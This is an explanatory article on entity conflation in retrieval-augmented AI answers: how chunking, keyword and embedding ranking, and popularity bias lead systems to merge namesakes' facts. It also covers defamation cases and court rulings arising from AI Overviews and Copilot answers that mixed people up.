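# Entity conflation when AI synthesizes answers from many retrieved documents

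## What is entity conflation in an answer built from retrieved documents?

Entity conflation is the error of presenting facts about two or more entities as facts about one. An entity is one particular thing, such as a person, company, drug, disease, place, or paper. People have always made this mistake with namesakes, but it matters more now that chatbots and search engines write one answer from many documents. Such an answer combines information from pages that a list of search results would keep separate.

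Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, supplied Llama-2-13b-chat with passages from Wikipedia and asked it for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model gave Hanley a birth date in 1936, which belongs to a swimmer of that name, and a death date in 1970, which belongs to a man known for American football. Wikipedia supports both dates, but neither man has both, and a reader who doesn't already know there were two Dick Hanleys can't tell that the biography combines them.

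### From the question to the cited answer

The dominant design for such systems is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection of documents and gives what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of the kind that companies now use, and its stages are fairly representative of other RAG systems.

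Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, short pieces that it stores and retrieves separately. In Chiang and Lee's experiment, a passage was 100 words of a Wikipedia article. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

An AI search system may turn one question into several searches. Google tells website owners that its AI search features use "query fan-out", in which the model writes several related queries and runs them at the same time. For example, a question about a weedy lawn might also produce searches for herbicides and ways to prevent weeds. If the question contains an ambiguous name, the extra queries are likely to contain it too.

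Next the retriever ranks passages by how well they match the question and picks the best candidates. In Leung and colleagues' pipeline, a second model, the reranker, sorts these again and passes on only the top few. The language model then receives the question and the selected passages in one prompt and writes the answer. Chiang and Lee's prompt held five passages, each under the title of its Wikipedia page. Llama still mixed up the two Hanleys, even though some of the titles carried a label in brackets, such as "Swimmer", and the prompt included a warning that some of the results might be irrelevant.

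The final step is adding citations. Chiang and Lee had the model write its own, while Google says its features show links to pages that support the response. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) counted between 3 and 24 web addresses per query for ordinary search-augmented models, 41 for OpenAI's deep research agent and 113 for the one built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Few readers will check whether that many pages all concern the same person.

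The identity of an entity can be lost at any of these stages. Leung and colleagues give an example from the first stage, when documents are cut into passages. They asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, but the passage with the answer referred to it only as "the country", because the name was in the previous passage. The retriever ranked that passage too low, and the answer was vague. In this case information was only omitted, but the same kind of cut can leave a passage about "the senator" or "the patient" with nothing to identify the person.

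### Names, entities and three routes to a mix-up

A surface name is a name as written in a question or document, and several entities may share one. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024), a test built from Wikipedia's lists of namesakes, gives the example of "Judge Day". Charles Bernard Day, Edward William Day and William Louis Day were all judges, so a question about where Judge Day was born has three right answers. Very different things can also share a name. A search for the date of "ACL 2024" brings up both a music festival in Austin and a conference on computational linguistics.

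One entity may also have many surface names. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority, for example, is also called the MBTA. People who build databases of facts deal with this by giving each entity a description and a unique identifier as well as a name. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) uses this method to distinguish entities that share a name. Ordinary web pages rarely include such descriptions or identifiers, so a system that reads them has to work out from context which entity a surface name refers to. This task is called entity disambiguation.

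Whether an answer conflates entities depends on how it reads. Under Chiang and Lee's test, a text conflates entities if it contains facts about more than one entity with the same name, but a reader with no outside knowledge would think it describes only one. One biography of "John Hemming" in their study starts with an explorer born in Vancouver in 1935 but gives him the grammar school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third, so all three appear to be one man. Another text covers two men called Joseph F. Smith, a Mormon church president and a Pennsylvania congressman. It passes because it introduces each separately, so the reader can tell them apart.

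There are at least three routes to the error. Identical names are the obvious one, and Hanley and Hemming both belong here.

Similar names can also cause conflation. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation researchers, asked two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, whether pairs of similar author names belonged to the same person. Both models answered "same" with high confidence for seven pairs. They were right about six, which were variants of one name, such as "Johnson, Kent" with and without a middle initial. The seventh pair was Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, two people with different Korean given names. The models were only matching records, but an answer that used those matches to profile either Kim would credit each with the other's papers.

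Shared coauthors misled the models about the Kims, which points to the remaining route to conflation, a shared context. Entities can be conflated because they appear in the same documents, even if their names are nothing alike. In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot falsely described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as a convicted child abuser and a conman. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) explains that he had covered the trials of people accused of such crimes, and blames word associations in the model's training text. That is an inference from outside the system, and pages that Copilot found by searching might have had the same effect. Leung and colleagues describe a case that certainly involved retrieved documents. Asked for the sentences of two defendants, M. Ward and Q. Ruiz, their system reported four years for Ward and, for Ruiz, a right to appeal "this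 judgment" within 30 days. Ruiz's actual sentence was five years. The researchers concluded that the model had wrongly combined facts about the two.

### Senator Grundy and the five types of answer

Two men named Grundy have served in the United States Senate. In the AmbigDocs example, Felix Grundy served from October 19, 1829 to July 4, 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from December 11, 1929 to December 1, 1930. Lee and colleagues asked five models, all from 2023 or earlier, when "Senator Grundy" served, using the same prompt for each. The models' replies cover four of the researchers' five answer types.

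| Type | Definition | Reply about Senator Grundy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every valid answer in the documents, each with its entity's full name | GPT-4: Joseph R. Grundy, 1929 to 1930; Felix Grundy, 1829 to 1838 |
| Partial | Some of the valid answers, each with its entity's full name | Mistral-7B: Felix Grundy, 1829 to 1838 |
| Ambiguous | One valid answer, without saying which entity it belongs to | Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5: Senator Grundy, 1829 to 1838 |
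| Merged | Several answers, without saying which belongs to which entity | Llama-2-7B: Senator Grundy, 1929 to 1930 "and again" 1829 to 1838 |
| None | The model declines to answer | No model did this |

One question is not enough to rank five models, and the larger counts are better evidence for a ranking. An answer is "complete" only relative to the documents supplied, so GPT-4's reply would still count as complete if the retriever had missed a third Senator Grundy.

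Lee and colleagues regard the merged answer as the most problematic of the five. If one user is interested in Felix and another in Joseph, the partial answer satisfies the first and at least shows the second that it is about someone else. The ambiguous answer is right for the first user but misleads the second. If the model declines to answer, both have to search again, but neither is misled. The merged answer misleads both because it describes a senator who never existed, and neither can correct it without going back to the documents.

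That ranking usually holds, but not always. An attentive reader should be suspicious of a reply that has one person serving in the Senate a hundred years apart and follows "again" with an earlier century. The user who asked about Joseph might do better with this reply than with GPT-3.5's, which leaves Joseph out. The dates given for Dick Hanley, 1936 to 1970, contain no such clue.

"Merged answer" and "entity conflation" also don't mean quite the same thing. A reply that Judge Day was born in "Alabama, Ohio or Rhode Island, depending on the judge" fits the definition of a merged answer because it doesn't match each state to a name, but nobody would take it to describe one man. The five types also don't cover conflation without a shared name, as in the Bernklau case.

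Should a model ever answer for only one entity? Lee and colleagues think so: where one bearer of the name is much likelier to be the one meant, an answer about that entity can be more use than none. The condition can be put roughly as a sum. Let *p* be the probability that the user means the likeliest entity, *W* the harm of a wrong answer and *c* the cost of stopping to ask. Guessing is then the better policy when

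(1 − *p*) × *W* < *c*.

If a user asks where a famous person was born, *p* is close to one and *W* is small, so a clarifying question would only irritate them. If they ask what medication a patient with a common surname takes, *W* is so large that even a 99% chance of having the right patient may not be enough to justify answering without checking.

Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) take a stricter view in *Who's Who*. Their example is George Washington, a name shared by the president, a Belgian-born inventor and a jazz trombonist. They treat a model's preference for the president as a bias that loses information, especially for users who know little about the subject, and recommend that the model list all the possibilities with citations. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because naming the entity takes very few words. Adding "Felix" turns GPT-3.5's ambiguous answer into a partial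 one, and a user who wanted Joseph knows to ask again.

Guessing leads to wrong answers when the user wants the obscure namesake or lookalike. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions that fit both a little-known correct answer and a popular entity that resembles it. The models could search the web and ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions. GPT-5 did best of 17 models, with 13.73% correct. When the researchers supplied the missing details from the start, the best score was 71.50%, and forcing models to ask before they answered raised accuracy from about 14% to 40%. So the models could have resolved the ambiguity but mostly did not try. Because the popular guess is always wrong in these questions, the scores measure how much guessing hurts accuracy in bad cases, but not how common those cases are.

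### Errors that look similar

In entity conflation, the answer takes a fact from a correct source but attaches it to the wrong person. This differs from inventing a fact that has no source. For example, when asked for the medical history of a patient, K. Mendoza, Leung and colleagues' system reported Parkinson's disease, which appeared nowhere in the retrieved text. *HAD* (2025), a classification of model errors, also puts confusion between individuals and fabrication in separate classes. The two are easy to mistake for each other from the answer alone. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) used a language model to identify speakers in meeting transcripts and checked names that might have been hallucinations. In 86% of one group of these cases, the name appeared elsewhere in the transcript, and the model had attached a real speaker to the wrong passage.

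A blend that a model makes from memory is a borderline case. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that models fuse several facts into a false one even when their training text contains only true statements. When a question sets several conditions, the more dominant ones overshadow the rest. If the fused facts belong to different entities, the result is conflation by the definition above, but it can't be traced to a retrieved document, and sorting the documents better will not prevent it.

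Sources can also disagree about a single entity because one is outdated or wrong. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) puts these two cases in separate categories, and the remedy for both is to weigh the sources against each other. This doesn't work for namesakes. Both Grundy pages are right, so a system that looks for the "more reliable" date will discard a true one. Pham and colleagues still use the term "knowledge conflicts" for documents about namesakes, so readers can't tell from the term alone which problem a paper has studied. In a borderline example from their work, one document calls George Washington a farmer and another calls him the first president. Without more context, these descriptions seem to contradict each other or refer to two men, but both are true of the same man. A system that separates namesakes too readily would make the opposite mistake to conflation, a false split, by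 treating one entity as two.

The last related error is a true claim with the wrong link, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls misattribution. If an answer says that Felix Grundy entered the Senate in 1829 and links to a page about the Tennessee weather, the citation is useless but the claim is still true. But suppose the answer says only "Senator Grundy entered the Senate in 1829" and links to an accurate page on Joseph R. Grundy. The sentence is true of Felix, but a reader who uses the link to find out which Grundy is meant will conclude that Joseph took his seat a century earlier than he did, so in this case the citation error is also the conflation.

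## Who has been harmed by conflated answers, and what have courts said?

Most documented victims of entity conflation are people to whom an AI system attributed someone else's criminal record, partly because such an error is serious enough to complain about. Of the six cases described here, only one has led to a court finding that the answer was false, and that finding is provisional. In the other five, the victim alleges the mix-up or journalists have reported it, and the explanation of how it arose is mostly inference.

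### Shared names

Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran. Jeffrey Battle, who spells his first name differently, belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*, searching for the veteran's name on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, produced a short text that combined the two biographies. In his complaint, quoted in BCLP's *AI and your business libel risks*, the veteran alleges that the text attributed to him a prison sentence for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States, and that it linked to the Wikipedia page of "Jeffrey Leon Battle". A notice with the text stated that AI had generated the summary from "multiple online sources", which were probably accurate themselves.

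Battle sued Microsoft without a lawyer, asking for money and a guarantee that the false text would disappear from Bing. The US District Court for the District of Maryland took its account of the facts largely from his filings and did not decide whether the text was defamatory. On October 23, 2024, it sent the dispute to private arbitration at Microsoft's request and put the lawsuit on hold. The conflation therefore remains an allegation, and the law firm BCLP says the public may never learn the outcome.

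A Google AI Overview, the summary shown with Google's search results, seems to have confused Ashley MacIsaac with someone else because of a shared surname. MacIsaac, a prize-winning fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, had a concert planned for December 2025 at the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia. Some community members saw the summary and complained about him. A wire report on the site of CKOM, a Canadian radio station, says that the First Nation confronted MacIsaac with the summary, cancelled the concert and later apologised to him publicly.

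Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026. He alleges that Google's AI Overview said he had been convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm. Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) adds that the Overview said he was on a sex offender registry. The convictions reportedly belong to another man named MacIsaac. News reports often give a defendant's full name once and then only the surname, so the model could have received a passage that identified the other man only as "MacIsaac", but this is a guess that nobody outside Google can check.

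He is asking for at least 1.5 million dollars. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, the false summary no longer appears and Google has not commented on the lawsuit. As of May 2026, no court had tested the allegations, though the First Nation's apology confirms that the organisers acted on false information.

### Shared stories

In one answer, Copilot attributed the offences of several defendants to Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains. Besides the child abuse, The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* lists false claims that he had escaped from a psychiatric hospital and had exploited grieving women as a mortician.

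German newspapers often withhold defendants' names, so Bernklau may have been the only person whose full name appeared in some of his articles. A system linking the crime to a name would then find only his. heise online points out that lawyers and judges could have the same problem, since their names also appear beside other people's crimes. Journalists established whom the facts described, and no court is known to have ruled on the matter. Microsoft removed the false claims, but according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 770*, that worked only for a time.

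Ed Hope is a British doctor with nearly 500,000 followers and a YouTube channel called "Dr. Hope's Sick Notes". In Britain, a sick note certifies that a patient is unfit to work. Search Engine Land's *Doctor* reproduces a Google AI Overview according to which the medical council suspended Hope in June 2025 for running a company that sold such notes. Hope denies this and says he has had no complaint, investigation or sanction in ten years of practice. He thinks Google's system combined his channel's name, a months-long gap in his videos and a real sick-note scandal involving another doctor, Asif Munaf.

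The Overview described Hope as a "reality TV personality", which supports his theory because it fits Munaf, a former contestant on *The Apprentice*. If he is right, the phrase "sick notes" linked the two doctors, and their names had nothing to do with the error. His theory is unconfirmed, and there is no report of an admission by Google or of a lawsuit.

When Search Engine Land repeated the search later, the accusation was gone, but the answer still failed to identify Hope. It described him as an online creator, "possibly related to gaming or streaming", and raised the possibility that he was a character in the soap opera *Doctors*.

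### James Keene and the killer in his story

James Keene pleaded guilty in the 1990s to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to gather evidence for the FBI against a fellow prisoner, the suspected serial killer Larry Hall. Keene's conviction was later expunged. His memoir about the experience became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

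Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) sets out what Keene alleges in his lawsuit against Google. In May and June 2025, people who searched for his net worth, or to find out whether he was still alive, received AI Overviews with four false statements. A comparison with Hall's record gives a mixed result:

| Alleged statement about Keene | Whose fact it appears to be |
|---|---|
| Serving life without parole for "multiple convictions" | Partly Hall's: he is serving a life sentence, for kidnapping |
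| Serving life without parole for the murders of three women | The life sentence is Hall's, but he has no murder conviction, so the rest belongs to neither man |
| Convicted of drug trafficking | A version of Keene's own record |
| Serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina | Hall's: he is serving life in the federal prison complex there |

The mention of Butner is the best evidence of conflation, because a model that was only inventing a prison sentence for Keene would be unlikely to pick Hall's prison. The model probably confused the two men because they are part of the same story. Every Overview cited a Wikipedia page that, Keene alleges, did not contain the false statements. Wikipedia's article on Keene does mention Hall's sentence, a few lines from Keene's own.

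No court has ruled on whom these facts actually described, and courts may not need to. A defamation claim depends on whether a statement is false and about the claimant, so Keene can win without proving that the life sentence came from Hall. Court records are therefore a poor source on how such errors arise, even when a case goes to trial.

On September 14, 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois let the claim go forward for every statement except the one about drug trafficking. At this stage he had to assume that Keene's allegations were true, so he made no finding against Google. The decision is useful for how he answered Google's two main arguments.

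Google argued that a disclaimer warns users that AI Overviews "may include mistakes", so nobody should take them for statements of fact. Keene replied that his lawyers had run test searches and seen no such disclaimer. Judge Durkin left that dispute for later. Google also argued that users could check the linked Wikipedia page. Durkin found no support in the cases Google cited for the idea that a link to a correct source cancels a defamatory statement. He wrote that many ordinary users would have no reason to click, and that the citations themselves suggest that the Overview is summarising facts from the linked page.

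Google also relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist in that case had chosen to use ChatGPT, knew from experience that it made things up, and had read several warnings. Durkin thought that someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into a search engine is in a very different position because they are looking for facts. If other judges follow him, the same false statement could carry more legal risk in a search result than in a chatbot's answer.

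Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a blog post based on the court docket, reports his allegation that the Butner statement appeared again on June 15, 2026, about a year after he first complained. He also cites newer Overviews that called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Those sound like exaggerations of his own past, which would make them a different kind of error from conflation.

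The dates matter because the court treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He says he complained three times in 2025 and that Google apologised each time and blamed its AI. Those apologies would amount to an admission of error, but so far only Keene has described them. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

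### The Munich ruling

The German case began with a search for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publisher, and *Betrugsmasche* (scam), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested. According to the regional court's judgment (LG München I, 2026), the AI Overview of January 20, 2026 began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, including subscription traps. An Overview six days later gave Medienverlag24 as another name for Verlagshaus24 and accused it of billing people for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls they couldn't remember.

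The publisher and a subsidiary, which produces books and magazines on technology and history, asked for an interim injunction. They said that the Overviews contained information about companies they had no connection to, and supported this with a sworn statement. Google replied that it could not know whether there was a connection, and offered no evidence of one. The court therefore treated the companies as unconnected when deciding on the injunction, which requires less proof than a full trial.

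The judges also looked at the sources. The first one listed was a law firm's warning about another company, and it did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected them with the other firms. The similar names probably contributed to the error, since Verlagshaus24 and Medienverlag24 both consist of a German word for a publisher and the number 24. The first Overview confused separate companies and accused the publisher of changing its name to make it harder to identify, giving the other firms' names as examples.

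Some of the accusations may not have come from the other companies. Google submitted customer reviews that complained about the publisher itself, citing unfriendly service and subscriptions that were paid for but not received. The court did not accept anonymous reviews as proof, and pointed out that they described poor service, not people who had subscribed without knowing it.

Google's main defence was that it runs a search engine, which only displays other people's information. German courts have long held that search engine operators have to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because they can't be expected to check third-party pages. On May 28, 2026, the court refused to extend this protection to the Overviews and held Google directly liable. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

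The theory rests on how the text was produced. The Overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and it contained claims that appeared in none of the search results. Only Google controls the algorithms that produce such text, and it can check an Overview against the pages it drew on without contacting third parties. The judges added that people need search results to use the internet well, but don't need Overviews.

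Another reason was that the publishers had nobody else to sue, because the law firm had written nothing about them. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, victims of a less obvious mix-up would have no remedy. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists this gap among the court's three main grounds. The argument is especially strong for conflation, because a conflated answer can defame someone even when every source is accurate.

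The source links did not help Google in Munich either. At the hearing, its lawyers said users know they can't trust AI blindly and can use the links to check. The court replied that a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if further research would expose it. It compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The judges also thought Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

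The court classed some of the text as opinion, including the claim that the publisher was known for dubious practices. German law protects opinions strongly, but the judges gave this one less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it relied on false facts.

The publishers did not win on every point. The court did not ban the claim about working with a debt-collection firm, because they had not shown it was false. It also refused to ban the claim that they sell subscriptions by dubious means, because it found that neither Overview contained it. That is odd, because the first Overview, shown in a screenshot in the judgment, ends with almost those words about a "known scheme".

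The German and American cases involve different legal questions. The publishers asked the court to order Google to stop, which under German law did not require them to show that Google was at fault, whereas Keene wants damages and has to prove actual malice. In the United States, Section 230 also generally shields platforms from liability for what third parties publish. Search Engine Land reports that some legal experts think it does not cover AI answers, because the model writes new statements. The Munich judges took much the same view of the equivalent European rules.

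Google disagrees with the Munich ruling and plans to appeal, according to a statement quoted by Xpert.Digital, a weak source for this claim. In July 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, an entry in a database of regulatory decisions, still listed the injunction as in force. A breach can cost Google up to 250,000 euros.

Google also argued that an injunction was unnecessary because the text had changed by itself. The text had indeed changed, and later Overviews warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. But after the first complaint, on February 2, Google replied only that it couldn't process it at that address, and a similar false Overview appeared on February 10. The judges saw no guarantee that the old claims would not return. The cases of Bernklau, whose false record came back after Microsoft had removed it, and Keene, if his allegations are true, suggest that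 their concern was justified.

### Can these cases show how common the error is?

These cases aren't representative, because of how they came to light. Bernklau happened to look up his own name, and MacIsaac heard about the Overview from the people who were about to cancel his concert. Both could see at once that the answer was false, and the accusations were bad enough to make news. An answer that gives someone a namesake's birthplace or employer is unlikely to end up in court, and the person may never see it. Hope doesn't know how long the false claim that he had been suspended was online or how many people believed it.

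Repeating the searches wouldn't settle the matter either, because Overviews change. The Munich publisher received a different one six days after the first, and Hope's went from describing a suspended doctor to describing a possible video game streamer. A correct answer today is no evidence of what users saw last month. Calculating an error rate would require the number of conflated answers and the total number of answers in which a mix-up was possible, and lawsuits don't provide either number.

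## Why does retrieval return documents about the wrong entity?

No part of a retriever's score represents whom or what a passage is about, so a namesake's passage ranks first whenever its wording is closer to the question. The right passage can also rank too low because it doesn't contain the name, or because hundreds of other documents have almost the same wording. The cause is rarely clear from a lawsuit, but researchers can identify it in tests because they know in advance which document is correct.

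### Two ways to score a passage

Keyword ranking rewards passages that contain the words of the question. The standard formula, BM25, dates from the 1990s and adds up a score for every word *w* that the question and the passage share:

score = Σ rarity(*w*) × *f* × (*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L*/*A*))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, *L* is the passage's length and *A* is the average length in the collection. The constants *k* and *b*, often 1.2 and 0.75, make each repetition count for less than the one before and put long passages at a disadvantage. If *n* of the *N* passages in the collection contain the word, then

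rarity(*w*) = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)).

A name's rarity falls when many titles share it. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) used these settings to search 144,523 titles of AI papers. A name that occurs in only one title has a rarity of about 11.5, while PRISM, which 148 of the papers share, has a rarity of 6.9 or less. All 148 titles match the name, so only their length and the other words in the question can rank one above another. Those other words also make up a larger share of the total score, so a paper with a different name can rank above the right one.

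Embedding-based ranking compares the list of numbers representing the question with the list representing each passage. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. This finds passages that express the same idea in different words, but it can miss exact strings. Anthropic's 2024 blog post *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the example of a search for "Error code TS-999", which may return text about error codes in general. The same problem affects names. Biographies of two judges called Day are likely to get similar numbers, and a biography of a judge with another surname may get numbers close to theirs. Many systems combine embeddings with keyword matching, which helps with error codes but much less with people who share a name, because a search for that name matches documents about all of them.

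### A passage without its subject

*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025), a study of what passages lose when software splits a document, gives the example "He became emperor in 1804." In an article about Napoleon, earlier paragraphs make clear who "he" is. If the sentence is indexed in a separate passage, that passage's entry contains "emperor" and "1804" but not "Napoleon".

Suppose a user then asks when Napoleon became emperor. A passage about his nephew, such as "Napoleon III became emperor in 1852", contains both the name and the title, so BM25 ranks it above the passage that says only "he". An embedding of the "he" passage can capture that it is about an emperor, but not which one. If only the nephew's passage reaches the language model, the answer will probably be 1852. If both do, the model may attribute both dates to Napoleon III, because only his passage gives a name.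 Even a careful human reader couldn't identify the emperor from the "he" sentence alone, because Jean-Jacques Dessalines also became an emperor in 1804, in Haiti.

*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* tested retrieval of passages that don't name their subject. In two sets of documents, on football and geography, a language model removed mentions of the document's subject from every passage except the first in each document. Every question named that subject. Retrieval was scored from 0 to 100 based on how high the right passage ranked among the first ten. BM25 scored 12.2 on football and 45.6 on geography, and the embedding model ModernBERT Large scored 19.1 and 56.2. ModernBERT's scores rose to 53.9 and 89.4 when another model first wrote a short description of the context for each passage. Ordinary documents repeat their subject more often, so the loss is usually smaller. On questions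 about Covid-19 research, which mostly matched technical terms, the descriptions made no real difference (61.7 without, 60.7 with).

Another remedy is to replace pronouns before indexing, as *CLAP* (2025) does. In an example from *From Ambiguity to Accuracy* (2025), "because she missed her train" becomes "because Alice missed her train". The method removed between a third and a half of the pronouns in four datasets, and retrieval improved, particularly with embedding models that average the numbers for all the words in a passage. But if the software misidentifies who "she" is, the index will contain a false statement where the original was only ambiguous.

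### Putting the name back

To solve this, Anthropic had a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, read the whole document and write a sentence or two to go in front of each passage. For example, the text added before "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter" names ACME Corp and the second quarter of 2023. In tests on code, fiction and scientific papers, an ordinary embedding search left 5.7% of the relevant passages out of its top 20. Adding the context reduced this to 3.7%, and using it in a BM25 index as well reduced it to 2.9%. Adding a reranker reduced it further, to 1.9%.

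Adding the missing context to a passage helps both the first search and the reranking that follows. *ConTra* (Hou and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a table of operating income whose heading, with the company and the year, has ended up in another passage. The search may then return a similar table from the wrong company, and a reranker given only the table can't correct the mistake. In a test with two Qwen3 models, one for search and one for reranking, the final ranking scored 64.8 on a 0-to-100 scale without added context. The score rose to about 69 when either model alone had the context, and to 75.9 when both did.

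They also tried PPLX-4B, an embedding model that encodes each passage with context from the surrounding document but leaves the passage's text unchanged. Its first ranking scored 82.1. Reranking normally improves results, but here it lowered the score to 73.1 because the reranker received only the plain passages, without the document's context. With readable context added before each passage, the score after reranking was 81.4. These tests use questions for which context matters, so the gains will be smaller in a mixed collection.

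### The right clause from the wrong contract

Adding a name matters most when the documents are nearly identical. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues searched 362 non-disclosure agreements with a standard embedding model, and more than 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong agreement (*Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, 2025).

In one case, a search for whether Evelozcity's agreement let the other party independently develop similar information first returned the heading of an agreement from a different company, ROI Corporation. The correct clause contained the phrase "independently developed by or for the Recipient" but not the name Evelozcity. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini summarise each agreement in about 150 characters and put the summary in front of every passage from it, and the search found the right clause. Across four collections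 of legal documents, these summaries roughly halved the share of retrieved passages that came from the wrong document.

Reuter and colleagues tested only the search, so the 95% figure isn't a rate of wrong answers. Their measure also counts every passage the system retrieves, so if an agreement yields 20 passages and the system retrieves 64, at least 44 must come from other agreements. Even so, a reader of those passages would see many clauses that fit the question but come from somebody else's agreement.

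They also tested summaries that followed a template from legal experts and listed the features that distinguish one agreement from another, but these worked no better than plain summaries. In the Evelozcity case, they led the system to the right agreement, but it retrieved the opening boilerplate. Adding BM25 keyword search also helped little with questions that name a company. With three quarters of the weight on keywords, the share of passages from wrong documents fell only from 19.3% to 18.2%, while the share of relevant text retrieved fell from 41.8% to 36.6%.

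Anthropic had tried general document summaries a year earlier and reported "very limited gains". The difference in results is probably due to the document collections, since a novel and a scientific paper are easy to tell apart without a summary, but two confidentiality agreements may differ in little besides the name of a party.

Company filings pose the same problem on a larger scale. For *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering*, Choe, Kim and Jung (2025) collected 145,897 reports from 516 large American companies. The tables in the 2023 annual reports of Amazon, Meta and Walmart have nearly the same layout and headings and differ mainly in their figures. Although each passage included a title, an ordinary embedding search with a reranker found 34.8% of the pages needed, and GPT-4o answered 29.2% of the questions correctly from the results.

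Their own system first chooses whole reports, using a summary of the cover page with the company's name and the period, then searches for passages inside them. It found 45.4% of the pages, and accuracy rose to 42.4%. The system also filters its results and searches again if something is missing, but the choice of report accounts for much of the gain, since accuracy was 32.8% without that step.

Newer systems use the company's identity more directly. *HC-RAG* (2026) gives a filing a higher score if its company and fiscal year match the question. *FinVeriQA* (2026) stores the stock ticker with every passage and searches only the latest filing of the company in question. This strict filter keeps out every other company's figures, but if the system picks the wrong company, all the passages will be about the wrong company and consistent with one another. The filter also depends on identifiers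 like tickers, which most people on the web don't have, so filtering by person would require grouping documents by person first.

### Popular namesakes come first

When two entities share a name, retrieval errors tend to favour the better-known one. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) studied this using "AmbER sets", which are sets of questions about entities with the same name, each detailed enough to identify one of them. One example is "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?", because only one Abe Lincoln, a trombonist, is known for playing an instrument. "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" would not qualify because it could refer to any of them. For the instrument question, BLINK, a retriever that links names to Wikipedia pages, ranked the president first and the musician sixth, below John Wilkes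 Booth and Nebraska.

The researchers built 7,330 sets automatically from Wikidata, a database of facts about entities, and discarded any property that two namesakes shared. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views in October 2019. The table gives their results for questions about people, in percent. TF-IDF is a forerunner of BM25, DPR uses embeddings, and Bootleg, like BLINK, links names to entities.

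| Retriever | Right page first: most popular namesake | Right page first: less popular ones | A namesake's page outranks the right one: most popular | A namesake's page outranks the right one: less popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2 | 7.3 | 27.9 | 76.1 |
| DPR | 19.6 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 27.0 |
| BLINK | 40.5 | 24.6 | 4.4 | 27.6 |
| Bootleg | 77.1 | 59.1 | 3.7 | 28.7 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that retrievers are about twice as likely to fetch wrong documents for the less popular namesake. That summary is cautious, because in this table retrievers confuse less popular entities with a namesake 2.7 to 10 times as often as they do more popular ones.

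Seven people who saw about 120 of the questions, each with three candidate pages, chose the right page almost every time, so the questions themselves weren't the problem. The best retriever found the right page for only 79.6% of the questions about people. The bias didn't come mainly from the models that wrote the answers either, since they did about as well on obscure entities as on famous ones when they received the right page. Three of the retrievers build on language models that were presumably trained on more text about famous people. TF-IDF involves no such training, but Chen and colleagues suggest that it favours famous people because their Wikipedia pages are longer and so contain more matching words.

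All four retrievers are now old, so these percentages are out of date, but the effect persists. *Association Is Not Similarity* (2026) examined 50 questions on which both a standard embedding search and an improved method failed. In about 30% of them, the right passage was lost among many candidates about popular entities, though that is only about 15 questions, too few for a reliable rate.

### What a shared name costs in 144,523 titles

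The best recent measurement of shared names comes from Ning and colleagues, who collected AI papers with a short name before a colon in the title. Of these papers, 28,152 (19.5%) have a namesake. The chance that two such papers on different topics share a name was 4.33 times as high in 2026 as in 2020–2022.

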